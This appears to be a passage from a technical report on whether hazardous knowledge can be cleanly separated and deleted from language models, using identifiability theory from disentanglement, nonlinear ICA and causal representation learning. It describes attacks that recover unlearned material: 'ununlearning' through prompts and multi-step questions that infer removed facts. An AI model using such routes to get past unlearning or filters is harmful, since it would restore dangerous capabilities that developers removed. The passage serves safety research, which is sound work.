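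Identifying the hazard block is enough to read it but not to edit it. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) splits disentanglement into two requirements and illustrates them with a generator that draws objects of varying size, shape and colour. A coordinate is consistent with size if fixing it keeps the size the same, even when the other coordinates change. It is restricted to size if changing it alone changes only the size. A coordinate that meets both requirements disentangles size.

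For removal, let d be the coordinates that the developer plans to delete and r the remaining ones. Let H(d, r) and B(d, r) be the hazard and the benign knowledge in the text that they generate. The two requirements are then

consistency: the average of [H(d, r) − H(d, r′)]² is 0;

restrictiveness: the average of [B(d, r) − B(d′, r)]² is 0.

Here r and r′ are two random draws of the remaining coordinates with d held fixed, and d and d′ are two draws of the deleted coordinates with r held fixed. If d is consistent, fixing it at a harmless value removes all of the hazard, because no value of r can restore it. If d is restricted, fixing it removes nothing other than the hazard.

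Neither requirement implies the other. Suppose a text has a hazard score of h = 1 and a biology score of g = 2, and that deletion sets d to 0 and leaves r unchanged.

| Learned coordinates | h after deletion | g after deletion | Requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = h, r = g | 0 | 2 | Both |
| d = h, r = g − h | 0 | 1 | Consistency only |
| d = h − g, r = g | 2 | 2 | Restrictiveness only |

In the middle row, d is exactly the hazard, so the developer has block-identified it. The deletion still halves the biology score, because r contains some of the hazard and g has to change to keep r fixed. In the bottom row, the deletion preserves the biology but doubles the hazard.

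Shu and colleagues show that a block is restricted exactly when the remaining coordinates are consistent with the remaining factors. To delete the harmful block cleanly, a developer therefore has to identify the benign block too, which is one reason the choice of retain set matters.

These definitions allow the factors to be correlated, which is realistic, but they test only combinations that occur. If every value of d came with a single value of r, then r and r′ would always be equal, and the consistency test would pass trivially. The second premise rules out this case.

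### Removed knowledge that returns

Even a clean deletion may not be permanent. Language models can learn from their prompts: given a description of an unfamiliar task, they can often carry it out without further training. Shumailov and colleagues argue that a user can exploit this to restore what a developer has removed, and they call the process "ununlearning". Let M be the original model, M̂ the model after unlearning some material X, and p a prompt that reintroduces it. The claim is that

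M̂(p + X) ≈ M(X),

so the edited model, with the right prompt, gives roughly the outputs that the original gave.

In one example, a developer has removed every mention of the word "bomb" from a model. A user then describes a substance with certain properties and gives it another name. If the model retains enough chemistry knowledge and can reason, it can derive a recipe. Better unlearning wouldn't prevent this, because unlearning can at best produce a model equivalent to one that never trained on the material, and the same prompt would work on that model too.

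Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They don't expect filters to catch everything harmful, partly because whether a query is harmful depends on its context. A refusal can also help an attacker by revealing which recipes are dangerous.

The argument rests on examples, and its strength depends on what the user has to supply in each. A user who restores the pump's password through the prompt must already know it, so the deletion has worked. The argument is stronger when the user has material they can't use without help, like Bogen and colleagues' chemist with a half-understood recipe. A model can explain that recipe even if it was not in its training data.

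Developers can try to block this route as well. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtered training data with circuit breaking, a form of further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous material. The combination was better at resisting attacks through the prompt. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) treats a similar effect as a defect. It found that leading unlearning methods often stop a model from using removed information even when the prompt contains the correct answer, and it modifies several of them to preserve that ability. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. A hospital may want a model that has no patient records in its weights but can still read one when a doctor supplies it, while a developer would not want a model to use a weapon recipe that way. Anyone relying on the fourth premise therefore has to decide whether "removing the hazard"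 covers material that users supply.

A user can get a model to infer unlearned facts from what it still knows just by asking the right question. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared direct questions with questions that require several steps of reasoning as ways to recover unlearned facts. The multi-step questions often worked better, which suggests that the unlearning methods had suppressed direct recall but left the supporting facts in place.

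One reply is to remove the supporting facts too, which Wu and colleagues call deep unlearning. A method that removes a set of facts U deeply unlearns k if k is no longer deducible from the facts that remain, that is, if k is not in Ω(K∖U, R). U is minimal if restoring any fact in it would make k deducible again. Minimal sets are usually not unique. The test data described the family relationships of 100 invented people, and for more than half of the facts in it, an algorithm found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets. For these facts, no single set of statements is "the hazard", so the developer has to choose which benign facts to give up.

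Wu and colleagues tried four unlearning methods on four models. When used to remove a single fact, the methods either left it deducible or also destroyed more than 20% of the irrelevant facts. They worked better on the larger models, but the largest had only about eight billion weights.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, choose the supporting facts more carefully. Their method questions a model to find chains of facts that lead to the target, then checks which chains really support it. It then selects facts that together break every chain, choosing the set in which the model has the lowest total confidence. They tested this on 100 facts about the characters in the Harry Potter novels. The table gives the results for Gemma4-31B-Base with gradient ascent, a simple unlearning method that trains a model to do worse on the forget set. The forgetting score measures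 how far the method has broken the supporting chains.

| Facts in the forget set | Forgetting score | Nearby facts with unchanged answers | Reasoning test | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Targets only | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

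The perfect forgetting score in the third row is misleading because the measure counts any wrong answer on a chain as a success, and the model's answers to nearby questions had changed too. The problem barely showed in the MMLU score. The minimum cut avoided the collapse but left more of the chains intact. Gradient ascent with the cut did better on the other model, Qwen3.5-27B. Its forgetting score was 0.93, but only 75% of the answers to nearby questions stayed the same, compared with 89% when the forget set contained only the targets.

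The method can break only the chains it finds. For Gemma, it found 1,376 valid chains, while a search of a knowledge graph built from the novels found 2,794. The method also worked less well with more targets. On Qwen, the average forgetting score fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to chains the search missed. A list of who is related to whom is much easier to search than the ways of reaching a dangerous result in chemistry.

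In the tiger case, cutting supporting facts reduces the damage that removal does to the model's other knowledge, but the second premise still fails. The developer still has to give up part of what the model knows about cats or zebras, and the method helps to find the part whose loss does less damage. It doesn't help with the software flaws, where the only thing to cut is the skill itself.

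## Labels, pairs and interventions that make separation provable

When a hazard has its own factor, as the infusion pump's password does, extra data can identify that factor where unlabelled text alone does not. Researchers have proved this for labels attached to observations, for pairs of related observations, and for data collected after someone has deliberately changed a factor. The theorems rest on different assumptions, some of which would be much harder than others for a developer working on hazardous biology to meet.

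### Labels that mark the context

An auxiliary variable is an extra observed quantity, such as a text's date or source, that the distribution of the factors depends on. Suppose journals, student forums and patents contain different amounts of biology (g) and hazard (h), but the same mixing function f turns g and h into text in all three. A false set of factors then has to fit every source, which is much harder than fitting one.

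In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) used this idea to prove the first general identifiability theorem for nonlinear ICA. Their method, time-contrastive learning, cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to identify the segment each data point came from. A perfectly trained network computes, up to a constant, log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x), which compares how likely the observation x is in segment τ with how likely it is in the first segment.

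This comparison removes the unknown mixing function. The density of an observation is p_τ(x) = p_τ(z)/|det J(z)|, where J is the matrix of f's derivatives. The determinant measures how much f stretches the space around z. This stretching is the same in every segment, so it cancels in the subtraction. The difference depends only on how the factors' distributions change between segments.

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, developed a more general version, the identifiable variational autoencoder. For a context u, such as a source of texts, the model is

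x = f(z) + ε,

p(z | u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u)] · exp[Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)].

Here ε is noise, and the product runs over n factors that are independent within any one context. Each factor has k statistics Tᵢⱼ, which are functions of the factor, with weights λᵢⱼ(u) that change with the context. For a Gaussian factor whose mean and variance both change, k is 2 and the statistics are zᵢ and zᵢ². Qᵢ is a baseline that all contexts share, and Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

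The main requirement is nk + 1 contexts that differ enough from one another. Subtracting the first context's nk weights from those of each other context gives nk lists of differences. These lists must form an invertible matrix L, so none can be a linear combination of the others. The function f must also be injective, meaning that different factors never produce the same observation, and the noise and the statistics must meet milder conditions.

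The proof takes two models that fit the data in every context, writes out the log-density under each, and subtracts the equation for the first context from the rest. Every term that doesn't vary with the context drops out, including the stretching by f. That leaves nk linear equations, and because L is invertible we can solve them to get

T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c,

where A is an invertible matrix and c a constant. The two models' statistics therefore agree up to a linear mixture.

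If k is at least 2 and the functions are smooth enough, a further theorem shows that A only reorders the factors and transforms each one separately. If k is 1, the same result requires a non-monotonic statistic, such as z². The result does not hold for Gaussian factors whose means change while their variances stay the same, because a rotated set of factors fits equally well, however many contexts there are. Sources that differ only in their average amounts of hazard and biology could fall under this exception.

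### What a harmful/benign label can settle

Two factors with two statistics each need 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 contexts. Khemakhem and colleagues' two-factor demonstration used five segments, and their method recovered the factors, while an ordinary variational autoencoder did not. In a larger test, with five factors and 40 segments, the recovered factors had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, while three methods without access to the segment labels failed. A hundred factors with two statistics each would need 201 contexts, but a label that marks texts as harmful or benign supplies only two.

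Suppose two factors, g and h, are independent and normally distributed among benign texts, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Among harmful texts only the means differ, at 1 for g and 2 for h. The log-density of harmful texts minus that of benign texts is then 2h + g − 2.5, so a perfect classifier of harmful texts learns 2h + g rather than h alone.

Now consider a rival model with the factors

h′ = 0.6h + 0.8g and g′ = 0.8h − 0.6g.

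The rival factors h′ and g′ are also independent, with variance 1. Their means are 0 and 0 among benign texts and 2 and 1 among harmful ones, the same as for h and g, so the rival fits both labelled sets perfectly. A typical harmful text has h = h′ = 2 and g = g′ = 1. A developer who trusts the rival and sets h′ to 0 ends up with h = 0.8 and g = −0.6. The text keeps 40% of its hazard, and its biology value falls from above the benign average to below it.

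Having nk + 1 contexts is sufficient but not necessary, and two can be enough if the developer chooses them well. Suppose biology has the same distribution in both contexts. The difference in log-density is then 2h − 2, so the classifier learns h itself. Hyvärinen and Morioka extend their theorem to such cases. Factors whose distributions stay the same across contexts no longer count towards the requirement, and the method identifies the others. With one varying factor and one statistic, the requirement is 1 × 1 + 1 = 2 contexts.

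The choice of benign texts therefore matters more than their number. They have to match the harmful texts in every benign respect, including range of topics and difficulty. The encyclopaedia text that Li and colleagues used as a retain set is very far from matching in this way.

Deleting a factor also takes a model outside the contexts it was fitted on. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies when two models that agree on the observed contexts must also agree on new ones. Its framework covers many of the known results on labels and interventions, because the proofs of those results all use differences in log-density between contexts. Yi, Lu and colleagues prove that agreement extends to a new context exactly when the equations linking the two models' log-density differences still hold there.

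Those equations need not hold in the example. Suppose both models describe a new context, advanced but harmless biology, as having mean 0 for the first factor and 1 for the second. The true model produces texts that average h = 0 and g = 1, while the rival's texts average h = 0.8 and g = −0.6, which is hazardous material with little biology in it.

### Applying these results to text

The theorem requires the factors to be independent within each context. Hazard and biology are unlikely to meet this condition, since they are presumably correlated even within a single journal. The theorem also assumes continuous observations, whereas text is discrete. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that their result covered discrete data too, but later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim. Their simulations still suggest that identifiability is achievable with discrete data.

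A more practical problem is that a model can learn a shortcut that predicts the labels without separating the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues built a data set in which one variable was enough to tell the segments apart. Time-contrastive learning classified the segments accurately but did not separate the factors. Their own method, which has to fit the whole distribution, not just the labels, did recover them. A classifier of hazardous biology might likewise score well by recognising the layout of a laboratory protocol.

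Some recent theory needs fewer or different labels, although *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) still describes an observed auxiliary variable as the dominant way to regain identifiability. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) reduces the number of contexts needed to two sufficiently different auxiliary environments. But it requires the observed variables to form a structural causal model, in which each variable depends on its causes among the others and on its own noise term. The words of a text don't obviously fit this model, since a single concept affects many words at once.

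*Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) gives each factor its own auxiliary variable. In the biology case, these might be an expert's hazard rating for h and a difficulty rating for g. The hazard rating must be informative enough that also knowing the biology would not improve a prediction of h. A coarse rating would fail, because among texts rated "hazardous", those with more biology are probably more hazardous.

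### Pairs of texts that share something

Comparing two texts is sometimes easier than rating one. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) studied pairs of images that share some factors and differ in others, such as two video frames of a robot arm in which one joint has moved. The pairs aren't labeled with which factors changed.

Their theorem assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, that f is smooth and invertible, and that the same known number of factors changes in every pair. Let S be the set of factors that one pair shares and S′ the set that another pair shares. If P(S ∩ S′ = {i}) > 0 for every factor i, then any model that fits the distribution of pairs recovers each factor, up to order and rescaling.

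An example with a third factor, w for writing style, shows why overlaps help. One factor changes in each pair. In pairs where g and h stay the same, two of the model's three coordinates must also stay the same, so those two can depend only on g and h, though they may mix them. In pairs where h and w stay the same, the same reasoning gives two coordinates that depend only on h and w. Since the model has only three coordinates, the two sets share one, which can depend only on h.

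Locatello and colleagues also tested the method by training more than 15,000 models on five image data sets. They found that the pairs were enough to learn separate factors reliably and to choose a good model without labels. Methods that used only single images had failed to choose good models without labels. But the theorem requires g and h to be independent.

The theorems on content and style by von Kügelgen and colleagues drop that requirement. Content is whatever both members of a pair always share, and style is whatever may change between them. The two can depend on each other, as long as almost every combination of factors has a nonzero probability. In the biology case, there must be some chance of seeing a recipe copied out by someone who understands none of it. Each style factor must also change in some pairs and be able to move to any nearby value.

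One version trains an encoder e, which turns a text into a short list of numbers between 0 and 1, to minimise

E‖e(x) − e(x̃)‖² − H(e(x)),

where x and x̃ are the members of a pair and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the outputs are. Suppose that only h changes within pairs. An encoder that outputs a version of g + 0.1h incurs a penalty from the first term, because its output changes whenever h does. An encoder with a constant output avoids that penalty but has the lowest possible entropy. The best encoder keeps all the information in g and none in h, so it block-identifies g.

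The theorem therefore identifies the part that does not change. Pairs that differ only in hazard, such as a paper and a version with the dangerous details removed, identify the benign block that the developer wants to keep, but not the hazard. In an earlier example, the remaining coordinate r was exactly g, yet setting d = h − g to zero doubled the hazard.

A developer could instead keep only the recovered benign block and build on that. This avoids having to find h, but the block may still predict much of h.

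Identifying the hazard itself requires pairs of texts that share the hazard but differ in everything else. Translations and paraphrases are not enough because they also keep the biology the same, so the recovered block would include it. An expert would have to find texts that give the same dangerous help through different biology, and such texts may not exist for many hazards.

Even the easier kind of pair is hard to make by editing. Von Kügelgen's group tested this with computer-generated images of seven kinds of object. Both images in a pair showed the same kind, so the theorem predicts that the encoder will retain it. When the researchers changed the rotations in the underlying scene and re-rendered the image, a simple classifier identified the kind of object from the encoder's output with a score of 1.00. When they rotated the finished image instead, the score was 0.33. Rotating an image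 also moves the object and can introduce variation that no change to the scene would produce.

Editing the words of a text is more like rotating a finished image than changing the scene it shows. For example, removing the dangerous sentences from a protocol also shortens it, alters its style and probably removes some ordinary biology.

Combining edits can help. Distorting the colours alone gave a score of 0.42 and taking small crops alone gave 0.14, about the same as guessing among seven kinds, but doing both gave 1.00. When the encoder's output had more dimensions than there were content factors, the extra dimensions encoded some style. A developer who overestimated the size of the benign block would therefore keep some of the hazard.

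### Interventions on a factor

Researchers use causal representation learning to try to recover latent factors and the causal relations between them. It relies on interventions, which are changes to the process that sets a factor's value. Suppose hazardous know-how (h) builds on biology knowledge (g), so that h = 0.8g + e, where e is independent of g.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) defines a perfect intervention as one that replaces the process generating a factor with a distribution that doesn't depend on the factor's causes. Choosing the level of hazard by lottery, whatever the level of biology, would be a perfect intervention. An imperfect intervention changes the process but leaves some dependence, as in h = 0.8g + e + 1, where h is hazard, g is biology and e is noise.

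Selecting texts by their value of h differs from intervening on h because selection also shifts the average of g. If g and e both follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, texts that happen to have h = −1 contain less biology than average, with a mean g of about −0.49. A process that forces h to −1 leaves the mean of g at 0. A developer who filters for low-hazard texts will therefore also get simpler biology.

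The number of interventions needed depends on the other assumptions. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) allows any smooth invertible f and any causal relations without feedback loops. For two factors, it proves that ordinary data plus one perfect intervention on each factor is enough, unless the distributions happen to match in a finely tuned way. For any number of factors, two different perfect interventions on each are enough, so a hundred factors would take 200 data sets. The analyst has to know how many factors there are, but not which factor each intervention changed.

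Imperfect interventions generally can't guarantee separation, as the biology example shows. If every intervention on h changes only the distribution of e, a model whose factors are g and e fits all the data. A developer who deletes e from that model is left with h = 0.8g, so the hazard that follows from biology remains. The developer couldn't detect this mistake from the data.

Ahuja, Mahajan and Wang (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at which values the factors can take. Perfect interventions that hold a factor constant identify it up to order and scale, while imperfect ones leave it mixed with a few others. For example, if the analyst already knows the factors up to a linear mixture and h is held constant in the data, a coordinate ah + bg is constant only if b = 0, so a coordinate that stays constant must be h. The survey *From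 Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) notes that this guarantee covers the factors someone intervened on. A developer who cares only about h might therefore not need to intervene on every part of biology.

*Beyond identifiability* (2026) further reduces the number of data sets needed. Under its model, that number grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, so going from 100 factors to 10,000 would roughly double it. Each intervention may change several unknown factors at once. Logarithmic growth is plausible because a few interventions can give each factor its own pattern of changes. Ten interventions, for example, allow 1,024 patterns.

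These theorems don't specify what counts as intervening on the knowledge behind a text. An expert could rewrite papers so that each has a fixed level of hazard. This would be a perfect intervention if the expert chose the level independently of the biology and left the biology unchanged. Replacing a novice author with a specialist would change both the hazard and the biology. Telling a language model to "make this less hazardous" changes the prompt, but the developer would still need to find out whether the resulting text differs only in hazard. Fixing hazard at zero is at least safe, whereas varying it over a range would require writing new hazardous texts.

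*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) shows that an identifiable representation need not correctly predict the effects of real interventions. The result depends on what the analyst assumes an intervention is. A developer who assumes that redaction is a perfect intervention on h may recover a mathematically unique factor, but that factor is the hazard only if the assumption is true.

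### Which data support a clean deletion

A deletion is clean if fixing the coordinates d removes all the hazard (consistency) and changes nothing else (restrictiveness). Shu and colleagues work out which of these two properties follows from labels, from rankings, and from pairs when the analyst knows what the two members share. The remaining rows of the table follow from the theorems above, given their assumptions.

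| Data | Consistency guaranteed | Restrictiveness guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard level of each text | Yes | No |
| Rankings of texts by hazard | Yes | No |
| Pairs that share only the hazard | Yes | No |
| Pairs that differ only in hazard | No | Yes |
| Pairs whose shared factors overlap in each single factor | Yes | Yes |
| nk + 1 sufficiently different contexts, with no linear mixture left | Yes | Yes |
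| Two perfect interventions on every factor | Yes | Yes |
| Imperfect interventions | No | No |

The guarantee in the first row assumes labels that give the actual value of h. A harmful/benign tag contains less information, and the guarantee doesn't cover differences in hazard among texts with the same tag.

Combining different kinds of data can provide guarantees that one kind alone does not. Hazard levels together with pairs that differ only in hazard guarantee both properties. Imperfect pairs can also help. If one set of pairs changes hazard and tone, and another changes hazard and length, Shu and colleagues' rules guarantee restrictiveness for hazard alone, because hazard is the only factor that changes in both sets.

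Networks sometimes separate factors even when the data doesn't guarantee it. Shu and colleagues trained 864 models on simple images, each with data that guaranteed only one of the two properties for one factor. They found that the two properties were strongly correlated anyway. They attribute this to the networks' built-in biases, but leave open why it happens. The correlation may explain why people have often believed that labels on a factor are enough to separate it. A developer's model might also separate a factor without a guarantee, but the developer would need other evidence to know that it had.

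### When two factors always change together

All the positive results above depend on g and h changing separately at least sometimes. Suppose that every pair of texts either shares both factors or has new, independently drawn values for both. The rotated coordinates u and v from the earlier example then fit the pairs as well as g and h do, because they stay the same when g and h do and otherwise take new values with the same distribution as before. An analyst with unlimited pairs of this kind could still choose u, and deleting it would again leave most of the hazard in place.

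The condition in Locatello and Poole's theorem fails here because no two shared sets overlap in h alone. Their proof shows that the pairs determine the two factors only as a group. Within that group, the rival doesn't have to be a plain rotation. The pairs also couldn't rule out the twist that Ghosh and colleagues constructed, which leaves some texts unchanged and scrambles others.

Labels fail in the same way. Suppose that hazard and biology are independent Gaussian scores within each source, both with mean 0 and with variance s in source number s. Their joint distribution is then circular in every source, so rotating the two scores by 45 degrees changes nothing observable. The weights for the two factors always change by the same amount, so the matrix L is not invertible, however many sources are added.

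If the variance of hazard were s² instead, the rotated scores would have a covariance of (s² − s)/2. This is 0 in the first source, 1 in the second and 3 in the third, so the second source would already rule out the rotation.

Adding more texts like those in Li and colleagues' forget and retain sets would leave the same ambiguity. The informative texts are the exceptions, such as harmless advanced biology or dangerous instructions that take little biology to follow. In principle, a small share of exceptions can be enough, since the theorem on pairs requires only that the right overlaps have a nonzero probability. With finite data, though, rare exceptions provide only weak evidence. Harmless advanced biology is much easier to collect than the dangerous instructions, because a developer can find it in ordinary journals.

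## Structural assumptions that replace labels

Labels, pairs and interventions all require collecting extra data about the hazard. A developer who has only ordinary text can instead assume something about how the text arose, such as a restriction on the mixing function f or on the factors' distribution. The rotated factors u and v from the earlier example fit the texts as well as g and h do, but they require a different mixing function f′. If f′ violates the assumption and f doesn't, the developer can reject u and v without any labels.

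Several of these assumptions concern the Jacobian of f, the matrix of its partial derivatives. Each column shows how one factor affects all the observations, and each row shows which factors affect one observation.

### Observations that single out a factor

*On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (Zheng, Ng and Zhang, 2022) assumes that the zeros in the Jacobian follow a pattern called structural sparsity. For every factor, some set of observed variables must have only that factor in common. Suppose x₁ depends on g and h, x₂ on h and writing style w, and x₃ on g and w. Then x₁ and x₂ share only h, x₂ and x₃ share only w, and x₁ and x₃ share only g. The assumption holds even though each variable depends on two factors.

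With only two factors, the condition is stricter because each factor needs an observation that depends on it alone. A set of observations can have only h in common if at least one of them depends on h but not on g. The table shows one pattern that meets the condition and one that doesn't, for independent Gaussian factors. The rotated factors are (g + h)/√2 and (g − h)/√2.

| | Meets the condition | Fails |
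|---|---|---|
| x₁ | g | g |
| x₂ | h | g + h |
| x₃ | g + h | g + 2h |
| Dependencies on g and h | 4 | 5 |
| Dependencies on the rotated factors | 5 | 5 |

Among the models that fit the data with independent factors, the method picks the one with the fewest dependencies. In the first pattern, any rotation that mixes the factors makes both x₁ and x₂ depend on two factors, which brings the total to at least five, so the method picks the true factors. In the second, rotated factors can have equally few dependencies, because h never affects an observation that g doesn't also affect.

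Counting dependencies can even separate some linear mixtures of Gaussian factors, because rotating the factors usually removes zeros from the Jacobian. Ordinary linear ICA cannot separate these mixtures.

The 2022 theorem for nonlinear mixing requires as many observations as factors, and with two of each, its condition allows no mixing. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (Zheng and Zhang, 2023) allows more observations than factors, which makes the condition much easier to meet. The earlier theorem also guarantees nothing about any factor if even one fails the condition. The 2023 extension recovers the failing factors as a block if the block's distribution changes across contexts, and then recovers the others individually. A block of one factor needs two contexts, and the other factors must have the same distribution in both. If hazard is the factor that fails, the developer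 again needs well-matched harmful and benign texts.

*Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) uses an assumption suited to text, that each factor has at least two "anchor features", which depend on that factor alone and all in the same way. In text, these would be words that apply to only one topic. The analyst doesn't need to know the anchors in advance, and the factors may be correlated. In a simulation with seven features and two factors correlated at 0.6, the paper's method recovered both factors, while an ordinary variational autoencoder missed one. Each feature must mean the same thing in every example, so a feature could be the count of a particular word, but not whichever word comes fortieth.

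The infusion pump's password would probably have anchors, since the password and perhaps the name of a menu it opens would appear only in texts whose authors know it. Hazardous biology in general seems more likely to fit the failing pattern, because words like "culture" and "titre" also depend on ordinary biology. In the tiger example, the word "tiger" depends on both benign pieces, so the method could at best recover those pieces. With software flaws, words like "patch" and "exploit" might anchor a factor for the author's purpose. Deleting that factor would change how the model writes about flaws but not its skill at finding them.

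Identifying the factors may not require zeros. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) instead uses the geometric condition that the factors influence the observations in sufficiently varied ways. Manring and Huang note that this requires many more observations than factors, which text could provide.

### Influences at right angles

The condition that Gresele and colleagues propose is called independent mechanism analysis. They illustrate it with a party where several people talk at once and microphones record the mixture. Each speaker's position determines how that voice reaches the microphones, and presumably nobody chose one speaker's position to suit another's. In a space with many dimensions, directions chosen independently are usually almost perpendicular. The condition therefore requires the columns of the Jacobian to be perpendicular everywhere. The measure of any departure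 from this is

c = Σᵢ log ‖∂f/∂zᵢ‖ − log |det J|,

which is zero when the columns are perpendicular and positive otherwise.

In the simplest mixing, the two observations are the percentiles h and g themselves, so the true factors have perpendicular influences. For the text with h = 0.90 and g = 0.50, the influences of the rotated coordinates u and v are about 132 degrees apart, and c is about 0.31. Converting the rotated Gaussian scores back to percentiles changes the right angle because the same small change in score moves the percentile much less at 0.90 than at 0.50.

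Gresele and colleagues prove that their condition excludes every rival built by Darmois's construction, unless the observations are already independent. They prove that it excludes rotated-Gaussian rivals only if the true f is conformal (angle-preserving) and the rotation mixes at least one non-Gaussian factor with another.

It is an open question whether other competing solutions remain. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) prove in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* that conformal maps are identifiable, with the usual exceptions for Gaussian factors. But with three or more factors and the same number of observed variables, conformal maps are a small class, consisting only of combinations of shifts, rotations, rescalings and inversions.

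For the much larger class of maps with perpendicular columns, Buchholz and colleagues prove a weaker result. No gradual deformation can turn the true f into a rival while keeping the columns perpendicular, the data distribution unchanged, and f fixed near the edges of the factors' range. This rules out a gradual version of Ghosh and colleagues' twist inside a disc, but not a rival that can't be reached gradually from the true f. Known exceptions also occur when the observed data look the same after any rotation. Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that typical cases are identifiable, but in August 2026 *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* still described full identifiability as unproved.

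The pump's password plausibly meets the condition, because it affects a few strings that little else affects. Hazardous know-how in general probably doesn't meet it, because more biology and more hazard both make "titre" more frequent, so their influences point partly in the same direction. The two pieces of the tiger example overlap in the same way, since both make texts about tigers more likely. Skill at finding flaws is one factor with one direction, so requiring factors to be at right angles can't divide it into attack and defence.

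### Factors defined by their effects

Except for the anchor-feature result and *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, the methods above require at least some of the factors to be statistically independent, which g and h are not. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) drops that requirement and defines factors by how they act on the observations. The factors can be correlated, though each must be able to vary slightly on its own at every point. If a factor has several dimensions, the theorems recover it as a block. Such a factor must be irreducible, meaning it can't be divided into smaller parts that themselves meet the criterion.

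Several criteria have been proposed for identifying factors without labels. Under the strictest, no observation depends on two factors. A looser one lets two factors affect some of the same observations, as long as neither affects every observation the other does. A third requires the true factors to have fewer dependencies than any mixture of them. One-dimensional factors are guaranteed to meet it if each shares less than half of its observations with the others. A fourth requires the factors' effects to add, so the effect of one factor can't depend on the level of another.

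Matthes and colleagues illustrate the limits of these criteria with pictures of objects. Shadows violate the strictest criterion because two objects then affect the same pixel. The looser criterion fails if an object is visible only through its reflection, since every pixel it affects also depends on the reflecting surface. A hazard factor has the same problem if it affects only words that a biology factor also affects.

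In the tiger example, whether the two benign pieces count as separate factors depends on the criterion. Suppose the pieces, a and b, vary by degree, and texts about cats depend on a, texts about zebras on b, and texts about tigers on a × b. Under the strictest criterion, a and b are not separate factors because both affect the tiger texts, so they can only be treated as one block. Deleting that block would also remove the model's knowledge of cats and zebras. Under the looser criterion, a and b are separate factors, but neither criterion gives a factor for tigers alone.

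The password could pass even the strictest criterion, and the skill at finding flaws would again be a single factor. In practice, overlap causes problems even at levels the theory allows. Matthes and colleagues could not directly optimise the criterion that counts dependencies, so they trained networks with a simpler penalty. In their simulations, the penalty worked well when the factors shared few observations, but training became more likely to end in a poor solution as the overlap grew.

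### Kinks in the density or creases in the function

Manring and Huang restrict the factors' distribution as well as f. They require f to be real analytic, which means that it equals its Taylor series near every point. The factors' density must have a kink, like the peak of the Laplace density, which is proportional to exp(−|z|).

Their proof depends on where the kinks can go. Suppose an analytic map T turns the true factors g and h into rival factors g′ and h′ with the same Laplace distribution. The formula for changing variables in a density then gives

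|g′| + |h′| − |g| − |h| = log |det J_T|.

The right-hand side is analytic, so it has no kinks. On the left-hand side, |h| has a kink along the line h = 0, and only a kink in |g′| or |h′| can cancel it. One rival factor, say h′, must therefore be zero all along that line. Comparing Taylor series on the two sides of the kink then shows that h′ equals h or −h everywhere. This argument doesn't apply to the rotated-Gaussian rival only because that rival isn't analytic. It uses the Laplace cumulative distribution function, whose second derivative jumps at the peak.

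In simulations with five or ten Laplace factors, networks built from the analytic function tanh recovered factors with an average correlation of 0.92 to 0.95 with the true ones. Networks built from leaky ReLU, whose graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner, reached average correlations of only 0.07 to 0.26.

*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues, 2022) makes nearly the opposite assumptions. Its f is piecewise affine, meaning it consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and its factors have a smooth density that is a mixture of Gaussians. These assumptions identify the factors up to an affine map, even if the factors are dependent, but this still leaves g and h mixed.

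Separating the factors requires them to be independent within each component of the mixture. Each factor's variance must also change by a different ratio between some pair of components. The theorem applies if the variances of g and h are both 1 in one component and are 2 and 4 in another, but not if both double. The components play the same role as the sources in the earlier results on labels, except that nobody has to observe which component a text came from.

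For text, f could be analytic only if the observations were continuous quantities such as word probabilities. The distribution of hazard is a bigger problem. If h can't fall below zero and most texts have very little of it, its density has an edge at zero rather than a kink in the middle, and Manring and Huang's theorem doesn't cover such a density. When they fitted the stock returns with an exponential distribution, which has this shape, factors from different training runs had an average correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.87 for the Laplace distribution. Knowledge of the password fits the theorem even less well, because it is a yes-or-no factor and has no density.

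A mixture of components is more believable, since texts fall into groups such as journals and forums. But hazard and biology are probably dependent within each group. Kivva and colleagues caution that the piecewise-affine assumption reflects the networks people use and may not describe real problems. On the stock returns, a model of the type Kivva and colleagues describe gave an average correlation of 0.48 between runs, which Manring and Huang take as a sign that those data don't meet its assumptions. In the tiger and software-flaw examples, even a perfect fit would recover only the benign pieces and the shared skill.

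### Identifiable in principle, not in practice

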